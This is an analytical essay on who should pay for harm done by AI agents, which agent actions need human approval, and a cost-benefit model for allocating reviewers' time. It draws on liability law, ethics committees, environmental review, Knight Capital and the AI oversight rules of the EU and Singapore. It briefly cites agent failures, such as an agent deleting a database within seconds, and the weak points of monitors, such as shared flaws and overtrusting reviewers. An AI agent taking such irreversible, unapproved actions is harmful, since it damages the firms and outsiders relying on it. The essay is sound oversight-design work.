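The firm that deploys an agent is usually the best target for a penalty. It knows which records the agent can open and which contracts the agent can sign, and it can take away those permissions or require approval. Its name is on the emails and invoices, so victims can often identify it. A solvent firm that expects to pay for a leak will compare the cost of reviewing the agent's actions beforehand with the harm that review would prevent, and it is better placed than a regulator to make that comparison.

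*How to Count AIs* objects that penalising the human principal does not deter harm that would have been impracticable to prevent. This is true of the care taken in a particular run, but the company still decides how much to use the agent, or whether to use it at all. Suppose the billing agent earns its company $150,000 a year before the cost of approvals. With approvals, the company gains $50,000 but still causes $100,000 of expected harm that it cannot practically prevent. A solvent company would stop using the agent under strict liability but continue under negligence, because a careful company would then owe nothing for the remaining leaks. Shavell shows that this is a general weakness of the negligence rule, and that it is greater for activities that remain dangerous even when people take care.

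Many firms that use agents have few assets to lose. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) describes AI legal services as a classic judgment-proof problem, because the providers are often early-stage companies with limited funds. These companies also often limit their liability by contract, and individual claims often cost too much to pursue. A missed filing deadline can end a client's case for good, but a client who would have to spend $30,000 to recover $20,000 won't sue.

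Customers who know about the risk can avoid a provider with a bad reputation or demand a lower price, but outsiders can't. If the purchasing agent leaks a bidder's prices, the bidder may never learn where the leak came from. The firm then avoids both a lawsuit and lost business, so being able to pay damages does not improve its incentives.

### Penalising the developer

The developer of the underlying model can observe failures across many customers, and a single improvement can protect all of them. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes two legal routes to making developers pay. Product liability covers harm from a defective design. Under the doctrine of unjust enrichment, a court may order a company to give up profits it made unjustly at others' expense. Neither route is well tested for agents, and the paper notes that no established doctrine covers failures of autonomous agents.

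A developer usually knows much less than the customer about a particular step. It may not know, for example, that the folder the billing agent is about to share contains patients' records. A developer that had to pay for every harm might restrict useful actions for all its customers to prevent a few disasters, while one that paid for none would have too little reason to make the model cautious. To divide responsibility correctly, a court must establish whether the model, the instructions or the permissions caused the harm, which makes each case more expensive.

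Making developers liable helps when the customer cannot pay for all the harm it causes. Shavell notes that extending liability to someone who has assets and some control over the injurer reduces risk indirectly. A developer that had to pay for its poorer customers' leaks could refuse to let them run an agent on medical records without approvals. But a flaw in a widely used model may cause harm at thousands of firms at once, and even a rich developer may be unable to pay for that. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds that developers of the most advanced AI may invest too little in safety research, because they are racing for market share and much of the research's benefit goes to competitors.

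### Can insurance fill the gap?

A billing company with $1 million could insure itself against the $50 million leak, but it has little reason to. At a fair price, 98% of its premium would pay for losses it would otherwise never bear. Shavell shows that a company indifferent to risk won't buy this insurance, and that a company that dislikes risk will buy it only if its assets are large enough.

A state could require companies to insure against the full $50 million in harm. A fair premium would be $500,000 a year without approvals and $100,000 with them. If the insurer can check whether the company has approvals and sets the premium accordingly, the company will spend $100,000 on them to save $400,000 on the premium. It will also stop using the agent if the agent earns too little to cover the premium and the approvals. Requiring companies to hold $50 million in assets would be cruder, because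 it would exclude a small company that could easily pay for the expected harm.

If the insurer can't check a company's precautions, compulsory insurance makes some companies less careful. A company with $20 million and no insurance would introduce approvals, which reduce its expected penalty by $160,000 a year. Once it has full cover at a premium that doesn't depend on its precautions, it gains nothing from approvals. This is an example of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss.

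Insurers can more easily see whether a firm has an approval system than whether its staff read what they approve. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) tries to give them better information by linking records of an agent's behaviour and setting to the losses an insurance contract has to cover. Such records could make prior review cheaper to insure than blind trust. They are less useful for pricing harms too rare to appear in them.

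*Acting with AI* (2026) reports that insurers are already introducing policies specifically for AI. It argues that insurance determines who pays but not who is responsible, and that it risks moral hazard unless liability depends on precautions such as verifying the limits placed on an agent.

Insurers in other industries have a mixed record. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, collects cases in which insurers audited their customers, enforced safety codes and paid for safety research. In other cases they underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to comply only superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers, where market pressure is weakest. For the most advanced AI, he recommends a narrow mandate that leads a few major developers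 to form a specialised insurer, ideally one they own jointly, to cover the catastrophic risks that ordinary policies exclude. He thinks this is unlikely unless governments intervene.

### Payment or consent

Damages put a price on harm, and anyone willing to pay it can go ahead. *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (Calabresi and Melamed, 1972) distinguishes two ways of protecting a right. Under a payment rule (a "liability rule" in the paper), someone may infringe the right if they pay an amount set by a court or another authority. Under a consent rule (a "property rule"), they must first get the holder's agreement, at a price the holder accepts. For example, a government can take a house to build a road if it pays the market value, but a private buyer needs the owner's consent.

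Calabresi and Melamed argue that a thief shouldn't simply be allowed to pay for what they took. An official price only approximates what a thing is worth to its owner, so willingness to pay that price doesn't show that the thief values it more. The thief also knew what they were about to take and could have asked the owner first, whereas a careless driver doesn't know in advance whom they will hit and can't negotiate with everyone on the road.

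An agent that is about to email a bidder's prices to a competitor is like the thief, since the firm can tell beforehand whose information it is. An agent that schedules delivery vans is more like the driver. Requiring consent therefore makes sense for an irreversible step when the firm can identify the people it would harm, can ask them at reasonable expense, and can't reliably judge from outside what the loss would mean to them. Errors in the price are more serious when the harm can't be undone. If a court undervalues the use of a van that someone took without permission, the owner at least gets the van back, but a patient whose records have leaked gets only the amount the court decides their privacy was worth.

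The same distinction applies between a principal and its agent. An agent that may sign any contract as long as its annual savings exceed its losses works under a payment rule. Requiring review before it signs puts it under a consent rule. For a $50 million supply agreement, the conditions for consent are easy to meet, because the principal knows it will bear the loss and the agent has only one manager to ask.

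Consent is hard to get when many people hold the right. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town whose 100,000 residents would each pay $100 for a park, or $10 million in total. The land belongs to 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each, or $8 million in total. Everyone could gain from a sale, but if enough owners hold out for a larger share of the $2 million surplus, the town never gets its park. A firm that needs 1,000 patients to agree to a data release faces a similar problem. If each has a 99% chance of agreeing, the chance that they all do is about 0.004%. The firm can avoid this by leaving out the records of those who refuse, unless the data are useful only when complete.

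Sometimes nobody can ask the people who will bear the harm. Future generations, for example, may inherit environmental damage they can't reverse. Calabresi and Melamed treat this as a possible reason for inalienability, which means that the law forbids people to sell a right. Someone's agreement today isn't enough if the loss falls mainly on others.

A consent rule also needs enforcement. If a thief who gets caught owes only the market price, theft is just another way of buying, so Calabresi and Melamed argue that the penalty must exceed the value of what the thief took. An AI agent has nothing to pay such a penalty with. To make it ask first, the state has to penalise the firm heavily enough that skipping consent is unprofitable, or the firm has to use software that blocks the step until someone agrees.

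## Which steps do existing institutions require to be approved first?

Researchers who experiment on people, US government agencies that lease out forest land, and brokers who send orders to a stock exchange all have to pass a check before they act. Anyone who skips the check breaks the rules, even if everything turns out well. Courts can also order someone not to act until a trial settles the dispute. These systems developed separately and use different tests to decide which steps need approval.

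### Proposing a decision and approving it

Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, split a decision in an organisation into four stages: initiation (proposing it), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out), and monitoring (measuring performance and giving rewards). A principal who judges an agent only by its results monitors the agent but lets it ratify its own proposals.

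Fama and Jensen argue that the people who initiate and implement decisions shouldn't also ratify and monitor them, unless they bear most of the financial consequences. A shopkeeper who owns the shop can do all four because they pay for any mistake. The managers of a large company mostly spend other people's money, so a board of directors ratifies their biggest decisions, and lower-level managers submit proposals to the level above them. Fama and Jensen were writing about human agents, but an AI agent bears none of the consequences, so by their reasoning someone else should ratify its important decisions. Their argument doesn't establish which decisions are important enough to justify waiting for approval.

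### Experiments on people

In a 1966 article, Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard Medical School, argued that an experiment is ethical or not from the start, and that good results can't make it ethical afterwards. *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, by Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, reprints the article with a commentary. Beecher described 22 cases in which, according to Proto (2011), researchers endangered people's health or lives without telling them the risks or getting their consent. Some of the researchers withheld treatment from soldiers with rheumatic fever, and others took extensive experimental X-rays of newborn babies.

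In another of Beecher's cases, doctors transplanted a piece of melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a dying woman to her mother. They hoped to learn about immunity to cancer and to get the mother to produce antibodies that might help her daughter. The daughter died the next day, and the mother died of melanoma 15 months later. If the antibodies had worked, people might have celebrated the experiment, but in Beecher's view success would not have made it right to try.

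Four months before Beecher's article appeared, the US Public Health Service had begun to require committee review of the research it funded. BioEdge's *A surprising ethical conversion* (2026) therefore oversimplifies when it credits the article with the creation of institutional review boards, the American name for ethics committees. Beecher trusted a conscientious investigator more than rules.

A review board must approve most federally funded research on people in the United States before it starts. The board has at least five members, including someone who isn't a scientist and someone from outside the institution, and members can't vote on their own projects. The board checks that researchers have kept the risks as low as they can, that the remaining risks are reasonable given the expected benefits, and that participants can give informed consent. A study needs review because it is research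 on people, whether or not it could do irreversible harm, although many low-risk studies qualify for an exemption or a faster procedure.

Nobody knows how much harm these boards prevent, because nobody can count the dangerous experiments that researchers decided not to propose. In 2023, more than half a century after the system began, the US Government Accountability Office recommended that health officials look into ways to measure how well the boards work.

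Requiring approval first can stop or delay useful work. Gawande (2007), in *A Lifesaving Checklist*, describes how intensive care units in Michigan used a short checklist, with steps such as washing hands, when inserting a tube into a vein. Infections from these tubes fell by two thirds within three months. A federal office then halted the programme because it counted as research on people and had not gone through the full review and consent procedure. The office relented early in 2008. Washing hands puts no patient at risk, so a rule that required review only for steps that could cause harm would have let the programme continue. Delay can also matter when a disease is spreading. *Ethics and Clinical Research*, an article marking the 50th anniversary of Beecher's article of the same name, notes that some commentators blame worries about ethics for delays and lost opportunities in Ebola research.

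### Environmental review

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 requires US federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a major action before taking it, if those effects are likely to be significant. The study, called an environmental impact statement, must discuss alternatives to the plan and any "irreversible and irretrievable" commitments of resources. The statute only requires agencies to describe these commitments, but courts have also used them to set a deadline for the study. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for much of the western United States, requires an agency to have the statement ready by the time it makes such a commitment.

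It can be hard to say when that happens in a project with several stages. An oil company, for example, buys a lease, explores, drills, produces oil and eventually leaves. When the government sells the lease, the company hasn't cleared any land yet, and nobody knows whether there is any oil.

The Ninth Circuit's *Conner v. Burford* (1988) concerned more than 700 oil and gas leases on about 1.3 million acres of national forest in Montana. The government had sold them without an environmental impact statement, reasoning that a sale alone would not significantly affect the environment. Some leases barred the oil company from using the land's surface without further specific approval. Others allowed the government to set reasonable conditions on drilling and construction but not to forbid them altogether.

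The court held that leases of the second type needed an impact statement before the sale. Environmental Law Reporter's *Bob Marshall Alliance v. Hodel*, which summarises a later case, explains that leases that fully barred surface use did not need one because the government could still prevent any disturbance. The irreversible step is therefore the government giving up its power to refuse, which may happen years before work on the land begins. An appeals court in Washington had reasoned similarly in 1983. According to the National Academies, that court let agencies postpone the review until after the sale only if they kept complete power to prevent surface disturbance.

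The government objected that it couldn't usefully study drilling when it didn't know where, when or on what scale it would happen. The court replied that the government could sell leases that barred surface use and decide about drilling later. Similarly, if a purchasing firm's agent signs a framework agreement that sets prices but doesn't oblige the firm to buy anything, the review can wait until the first order. If the agreement includes a minimum purchase, the firm has to do the review before the agent signs.

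A right to refuse later doesn't help much if nobody uses it. The trial judge in *Conner* had wanted impact statements for both types of lease, fearing a "piecemeal invasion of the forests" in which each small step looked acceptable. The appeals court disagreed about impact statements but was stricter about endangered species, such as the grizzly bears that lived there. Although every lease let the government forbid activities likely to jeopardize a protected species, the court required a study of the whole project, from leasing to abandonment, before the sale.

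Other courts have allowed review in stages. Environmental Law Reporter's *False Pass, Village of v. Clark* summarises a ruling that selling offshore leases was not an irreversible commitment, under a statute that adds further reviews at later stages. In 1987 another appeals court accepted a lease sale in Wyoming without an impact statement because development plans were not yet concrete enough to study. The National Academies suggested a compromise for unexplored land, in which leases would at first allow only exploratory wells.

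The agency that proposes a project also prepares the study and makes the final decision, so there is no separate ratifier in Fama and Jensen's sense. Opponents can sue, but a court checks only whether the agency studied the effects properly. If it did, it may go ahead even with a harmful project. The law is therefore weak protection against bad decisions, though it forces agencies to examine the harm and publish what they find.

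Environmental review has also been slow. The White House Council on Environmental Quality reported in 2020 that impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took four and a half years on average. In its brief in *Sun Exploration and Production Company v. Donald P. Hodel*, the Department of Justice warned that the *Conner* ruling could be unmanageable if lower courts demanded information that nobody could have at the leasing stage. A review at that point would add delay without resolving the uncertainty.

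Since 2023, all three branches of the US government have cut the process back:

- In June 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for an impact statement and one year for a shorter assessment, and limited most statements to 150 pages. It also narrowed the wording about irreversible commitments to federal resources.
- In May 2025 the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, about an 88-mile railway that would carry oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had found fault with an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages because it did not fully examine the extra drilling and refining. The Supreme Court reversed this, and told judges to defer to agencies on how much to study.
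- In 2025 the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew the regulations that had guided all agencies since 1978, and it made the withdrawal final in January 2026. Agencies now follow their own procedures.

The Supreme Court ruled on how much an agency must study. It did not address when the study must be ready, the issue in *Conner*.

### Orders to a stock exchange

A person cannot review each order when a program sends more than a thousand a second. This happened at Knight Capital, a US brokerage firm, on August 1, 2012. The SEC (2013), which regulates US securities markets, found that Knight had incorrectly installed new code in the program that passed orders to the market. The mistake activated a defective function that Knight had left in the program for years, and the program no longer registered when it had filled an order. In 45 minutes it sent more than 4 million orders while trying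 to fill 212 from customers.

By then Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and sold short about $3.15 billion of others, according to the SEC order quoted by Courthouse News. (Selling short means selling borrowed shares that the seller must later buy back.) Knight could close these positions only by trading again at worse prices, and it lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million for every minute the program ran.

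The Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, already required brokers to have controls against such accidents. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the controls must cover erroneous and duplicate orders, and orders that would take the total above preset credit and capital limits. Software checks every order before it reaches the market. Seward & Kissel's *SEC Fines Knight Capital $12 Million* quotes the SEC's aim of protecting not only brokers but also other market participants and the stability of the financial system.

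A simple check could have limited Knight's losses. The SEC noted that the firm had no adequate control just before orders reached the market, such as one comparing the orders leaving the program with those that had entered it. A program can compare 4 million with 212 far faster than a person can. Knight had some financial controls, but it had not connected them to the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating.

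The case also shows how a review can become box-ticking. Knight's review of its controls consisted largely of listing them and confirming that they worked as intended, and didn't focus on what would happen if the order program malfunctioned. Before the market opened that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 automated emails that identified an error. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

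The SEC fined Knight $12 million, less than 3% of the $460 million the accident had already cost it. A firm that can lose that much in a morning has a strong financial reason to be careful, so the accident shows the limits of relying on penalties, even when the firm itself bears the loss. The accident is weaker evidence that the rule works, because the rule had been adopted two years earlier and didn't prevent it, although Knight lacked controls that the rule required.

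### Preliminary injunctions

A lawsuit can take years, and one side may do lasting damage before it ends. A judge can prevent this with a preliminary injunction, but has to decide on incomplete evidence. Posner (1986), in *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited*, put the decision into a formula. The judge should grant the injunction only if

P × Hp > (1 − P) × Hd

P is the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. Hp is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the injunction, and Hd is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. The left side is the expected harm from wrongly refusing, and the right side is the expected harm from wrongly granting.

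Suppose the plaintiff has a 40% chance of winning and would suffer $10 million of irreparable harm without an injunction, while the defendant would suffer $5 million with one. The expected harm from wrongly denying the injunction is 40% of $10 million, or $4 million. The expected harm from wrongly granting it is 60% of $5 million, or $3 million. The judge should therefore grant the injunction, even though the plaintiff will probably lose the trial. If the defendant's harm were $7 million, the expected harm from wrongly granting it would be $4.2 million, and the judge should refuse.

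The formula counts only harm that damages could not later compensate. This is why a plaintiff who gets an injunction normally has to post a bond, which the court can use to compensate the defendant if the injunction turns out to be a mistake. If a bond could cover $4 million of the defendant's $5 million in harm, only $1 million would be irreparable, and the plaintiff would need only a 9% chance of winning, compared with 33% without the bond.

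Hospital Products made surgical staplers and American Hospital Supply distributed them. In June 1985 the manufacturer declared their contract over and told dealers so by telegram. The distributor held unsold staplers worth between $10 million and almost $30 million, which dealers might now be reluctant to buy. A judge ordered the manufacturer to honor the contract until the trial, and the appeals court upheld the order.

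The distributor's possible loss was an ordinary business loss, which a court can usually compensate. Posner considered it irreparable mainly because the manufacturer was insolvent and could not have paid the damages. The difficulty of measuring a loss mattered less, since an award based on a rough estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. If a rich company had committed the same breach of contract, the loss might have been reparable, so a firm can't tell whether its agent's mistake would be irreparable without knowing who would have to pay the damages.

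The formula also works for a manager deciding whether to delay an agent's supply contract. The manager compares the expected loss from a bad contract with the expected loss from delay, which amounts to Bernanke's rule for investors.

Posner accepted that judges usually can't quantify these factors and said that the formula was "not offered as a new legal standard". Nobody in the case had tried to put a figure on the distributor's loss. Luther Swygert, who dissented, worried that the formula would encourage lawyers to dress up their arguments in numbers. That is a fair objection to using the formula as a calculation, but it is still a useful reminder that stopping a step can also do irreparable harm. Hospital Products filed for bankruptcy two months after the injunction and blamed the injunction for it. Posner doubted this explanation, because the company had never asked the trial judge to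 lift the order, but he agreed that the costs of a bankruptcy belong in the comparison.

### Official rules for AI agents

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can understand and monitor them, disregard or reverse their output, and halt them with a stop button or something similar. With one exception, the article doesn't expressly require anyone to approve a step beforehand. A stop button would not have saved PocketOS's database, which was gone in nine seconds. But the article also requires oversight to match a system's risks and autonomy, so a regulator could reasonably conclude that some agents need an approval step.

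The exception is for systems that identify people remotely, for instance from camera images. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law considers this rule disproportionate, even though a false match there could lead to a wrongful arrest.

None of this applies yet. The high-risk rules were to start applying in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

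The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that agents are not a separate category, so an agent comes under Article 14 only if it counts as a high-risk system. Ordinary purchasing is not on the list of high-risk uses. The Commission calls its thinking about agents preliminary. Hogan Lovells reports that under the Commission's draft guidelines, a provider can't take a system out of the high-risk category just by adding human oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that a provider's basic task is to make a complete list of the agent's external actions. An organisation needs such a list in any case, because it can't require approval for actions it doesn't know the agent can take.

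Singapore has gone into much more detail, though only as guidance. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority, advises organisations to define checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action. It suggests four kinds:

- High-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or anything that may create legal liability.
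- Irreversible actions, such as permanently deleting data, sending communications or making payments.
- Unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
- Actions chosen by the user, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA recommends blocking an action by default if the approval system fails or if the agent tries something new that no policy covers. It prefers limits built into the software over instructions that the agent may not follow. One of its case studies resembles the Market Access Rule. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses an agent to run its payroll. Each month the head of human resources caps the total bank transfer, and the hardware blocks any payment outside the authorised limits.

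In another case study, the software company Dayos sorted its internal IT requests by how serious a mistake could be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its AI agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%. A reviewer audits a sample of the first group every two weeks, on the grounds that all those actions are reversible.

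That group includes requests for access. As in the Meta incident, Dayos could withdraw access that its agent had granted to the wrong person, but it could not undo what that person had read. The three questions are sensible, but Dayos seems to have considered only whether it could reverse the setting, not whether it could reverse the consequences.

IMDA also advises organisations to track how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how long they take to respond, since very few rejections or very quick responses may mean that reviewers approve without thinking.

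### Comparing the triggers

| System | What triggers the check | Who reviews | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics committee | Research on people | A committee that includes an outsider | Risks, expected benefits and consent |
| Environmental review | A major action with significant effects, before any irreversible commitment | The agency itself, subject to lawsuits | Environmental effects and alternatives |
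| Market Access Rule | Every order | Software | Errors, duplicates and total exposure |
| Preliminary injunction | A request from someone who fears irreparable harm | A judge | The likely winner and the irreparable harm to each side |
| IMDA's framework | High stakes, irreversibility, unusual behaviour or a user's own limit | A person chosen by the organisation | Whether the proposed action should go ahead |

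Institutions rarely require approval for an action only because it is irreversible. Environmental review also requires significant effects, and a judge weighs the harm to both sides before granting an injunction. IMDA's suggestions are broader, because they list irreversible actions separately from high-stakes ones. An organisation that followed them literally would need someone to approve every email its purchasing agent sends to a supplier, even routine ones, because a sent email can't be undone.

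Size is the easiest trigger to automate. A spending limit would catch both the $50 million supply agreement and the 10,000 printers for an office of 12. The firm should also apply the limit to the running total, as the Market Access Rule does, so that an agent can't get around it with many small orders. But a spending limit would miss the email that reveals one bidder's prices to another, because the email costs nothing to send.

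A trigger based on harm to people who haven't agreed to it would cover that email. The firm may risk its own money, but the bidder never agreed to let the firm risk the bidder's secrets. Beecher's argument applies here, because a good quarter for the firm does not make the disclosure acceptable. Environmental review and the Market Access Rule also protect outsiders, but ethics committees go furthest, since they require the person's consent and also check the risks.

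Some steps meet all of these tests but aren't worth reviewing yet, because the reviewer couldn't tell a good decision from a bad one, as with the Wyoming leases. *Conner* suggests that the firm should then keep its right to refuse or, if it can't, delay the step until there is something to review. Software can judge fewer things than a human reviewer can. For example, it can count orders reliably but can't easily judge whether a supplier is sound.

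Critics of delay are right that reviewers have more reason to fear a wrong approval than a wrong refusal. A committee that approves a fatal experiment will face an inquiry, but patients who die because a useful treatment arrived a year late will probably never know a committee was involved. The injunction formula is the only one of these tests that puts both errors on the same scale. A firm can do something similar by recording what each delayed contract cost it, alongside the bad contracts its reviewers stopped.

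## Which steps are worth a reviewer's time?

A firm that can put a dollar figure on both kinds of reviewer error can also work out which steps to review in the first place. Let p be the chance that a proposed step is bad, and L the unrecoverable loss if a bad step goes ahead, including losses to outsiders. Without review, the expected loss is p × L. A reviewer who catches a bad step with probability d reduces this to p × (1 − d) × L, so the review saves p × d × L. The firm should review the step if

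p × d × L > cost of review + cost of delay + cost of wrong refusals

The last term is (1 − p) × f × G, where f is the chance that the reviewer refuses a good step and G is the value of that step. If reviewers were free and never made mistakes, the rule would reduce to Bernanke's comparison between the loss from delay and the expected loss from a mistake. In a 1947 case about a barge that had drifted into other boats, the American judge Learned Hand similarly weighed the burden of a precaution against the probability and size of the injury. Hand's test has no separate term for d, which often determines whether a review is worth anything.

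### A contract and an email

Suppose the purchasing agent proposes a contract and an email. For each, p is 1%, d is 60% and a review costs $40: $18 for nine minutes of the reviewer's time, $12 for the delay and $10 for wrong refusals. These figures are illustrative.

| Step | Loss if bad (L) | Review saves (p × d × L) | Review costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | $50,000 | $300 | $40 | Review |
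| Email | $200 | $1.20 | $40 | Don't review |

Even a one-minute, $2 look at the email would cost more than it saves. With these values of p and d, a $40 review saves more than it costs only when L is above about $6,700.

Both steps are irreversible, so irreversibility alone doesn't justify a review, though some designs for AI agents treat it as enough. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for people and agents to work together. Its instructions for a model that decides when to ask the user require approval for any irreversible action, such as sending an email. A formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) likewise sends every action on a list of irreversible ones to a human, whatever the stakes. If the purchasing agent's 80 irreversible calls a month were two such contracts and 78 such emails, reviewing them all would cost $3,200. The two contract reviews would cost $80 of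 that and save $600, while the 78 email reviews would cost $3,120 and save about $94.

Some emails are much more dangerous than the average one. Suppose an email quotes a bidder's prices to an outside address while a tender is open. If there is a 10% chance that it is going to the wrong company, and that mistake would cost $100,000, reviewing the email would save $6,000. "Emails" is therefore too broad a group, and the firm should apply the rule to the narrowest groups of steps it can tell apart in advance.

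The rule also treats a 1% chance of losing $50 million as no worse than a certain loss of $500,000. If losing $50 million would bankrupt a firm, the firm should give that loss extra weight.

If all the steps in a group have the same p, d, L and costs, the rule gives the same answer for each, so the firm should review all of them or none. The statistician W. E. Deming derived a similar criterion for factories that inspect parts. Papadakis, an engineer who applied it to several manufacturing cases, explains that it assumes the production process is monitored continuously, so that no parts made while it was out of control reach the inspector. Reviewing a random tenth of the agent's contracts would help the firm estimate p, but would not reduce the risk from the other nine tenths.

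Reviewing only some of a group can make sense when errors spread. An agent that records the wrong bank account for a supplier, for example, may use it for later payments. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the expected cost per action as

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions without review, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how far errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If β is zero, it is again best to review every action or none. But if c = $40, h = $20 and β = 1, reviewing everything and reviewing nothing each cost $40 per action, while reviewing half costs $35. The model assumes that reviewers catch every error and that all actions are alike, so the firm can't use it to choose which half to review.

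### How long to look, and when looking is useless

A reviewer who looks longer finds more, so the firm can partly choose d. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, uses a formula from search theory:

d = 1 − e^(−V/κ)

V is the time spent checking and κ (kappa) is the average time it takes to find an existing error. If κ is ten minutes for contracts, nine minutes of checking gives a d of about 60%, and another nine would catch about 60% of the remaining errors. The reviewer should stop when one more minute costs more than it saves. At $2 a minute, that happens after κ × ln(pL/2κ), or about 32 minutes for the contract, when d is 96%. This longer review costs $86 instead of $40 but saves $480 instead of $300, so the firm gains $134 more than it would from the nine-minute review. For the email, even the first minute of checking would cost more than it saves.

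A review is not worth its cost when the reviewer can't see the error. If nothing in the contract documents reveals that the supplier is insolvent, d stays at zero after an hour of reading, and the firm has paid for the review and the delay without reducing its risk, however large L is. For the $50,000 contract, a $40 review is worthwhile only if d is above 8%. When d is lower, the firm needs better information, such as an audit of the supplier, more than it needs another reviewer.

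A reviewer's belief about p can also change d. Lijo had an AI reviewer check short briefs, each with nine figures from company filings. When told that the AI writing the briefs made errors a tenth as often as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures on average and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of the briefs. When told the true error rate, it let none through. The experiment tested only one AI model, with explicit costs, so people might respond differently, but the mechanism is plausible for anyone who has to divide their time.

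Overestimating p is therefore safer than underestimating it. In Lijo's model, with κ at five minutes and an error rate well above the level that justifies checking, people spend 33.5 minutes per task if the rate is underestimated tenfold, including time later spent dealing with missed errors, but only seven if it is overestimated tenfold.

A firm can estimate d by planting known errors among the agent's proposals and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the estimate is 60%, but the true figure could easily be from 45% to 74%. The estimate will be too high if the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends planting errors in this way and limiting each reviewer's workload. When requests exceed the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more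 reviewers.

### When there are more steps than hours

If a firm can't review every step worth reviewing, it should rank them by how much each minute of review saves. Suppose a reviewer has 30 minutes left today and the agent has proposed five steps. For simplicity, the table leaves out the costs of delay and wrong refusals.

| Step | p | d | L | Review saves | Minutes | Saved per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
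| Contract | 1% | 60% | $50,000 | $300 | 9 | $33 |
| File sent to an outsider | 1% | 70% | $40,000 | $280 | 10 | $28 |
| Three-year supply agreement | 1% | 60% | $100,000 | $600 | 30 | $20 |
| Advance payment to a new supplier | 20% | 1% | $20,000 | $40 | 20 | $2 |
| Email | 1% | 60% | $200 | $1.20 | 5 | $0.24 |

The advance payment is by far the most likely to be a mistake, but the reviewer has almost no way of finding out whether it is one. Ranking by p alone would put it first and use 20 minutes of the reviewer's time to save $40.

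Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, demonstrated the same problem with AI-generated answers. They ranked answers by multiplying the chance of an error by how easily someone could correct it and how much it mattered, then dividing by the cost of review. In their test, 360 of 720 answers were wrong and there was time to review 144. Ranking by the chance of an error alone selected nearly all wrong answers, but the available evidence was enough to correct only about 43 of them. The fuller ranking raised this to about 102, but left more of the severe errors unreviewed because they were harder to correct. That drawback matters less for a contract, since a reviewer can refuse a bad one without knowing how to fix it. The test used artificial errors and automatic corrections, with no human reviewers.

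Working down a ranked list doesn't always give the best result. In the table, the reviewer would check the contract and the file, saving $580, and would then have 11 minutes left, too few for the supply agreement. Checking only the supply agreement would have saved $600. As Park and colleagues note, finding the best selection is a knapsack problem, which means choosing which items of different sizes and values to pack into a limited space. The list is usually close enough. A reviewer who is short of time also has reason to do shorter reviews, because the first nine minutes on the contract save $300 and the next 23 save only $180.

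There is some evidence that people are less involved in an agent's work when the task is complex. Anthropic found some form of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones. Complex tasks don't always have higher stakes, but an agent is probably more likely to make a mistake on them.

### How rare errors accumulate

Even a 0.1% chance of a serious error per step adds up over many steps. If the agent takes 80 irreversible steps a month, each with that chance, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one serious error in a month is 1 − 0.999⁸⁰, or 7.7%. Over a year of 960 steps, it is about 62%.

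Reviewing every step with a d of 60% would reduce the yearly chance to 32%. Reviewers would have to catch about 95% of the errors to reduce it to 5%. The review rule already accounts for this accumulation, because expected losses add up from step to step. The yearly chance is useful for deciding whether to use the agent at all. A firm that couldn't survive one serious error shouldn't run an agent that makes about one a year.

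The calculation changes if the steps share a cause of failure, as they may when the firm runs many copies of one model. In an extreme case, there is a 0.1% chance each month that a new kind of document arrives and makes every copy fail on all 80 steps. The average is still 0.08 errors a month, and the chance of any error in a year falls from 62% to 1.2%. But if such a document did arrive, it would cause 80 errors in a single month, which would cost $4 million at $50,000 each.

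A shared flaw is also harder to detect in advance. The firm could run the agent for years without an error and wrongly conclude that it is safe, and thousands of successful tests on ordinary documents would reveal little about the unusual one. Using another copy of the model as the reviewer may not help. Two independent reviewers who each catch 60% of errors together catch 84%, but two that miss the same errors still catch only 60%. The one advantage is that a single error can reveal a shared flaw. If the 80 steps take effect one after another and someone notices the first failure quickly, the firm can stop the rest.

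### Can the firm review less as the agent improves?

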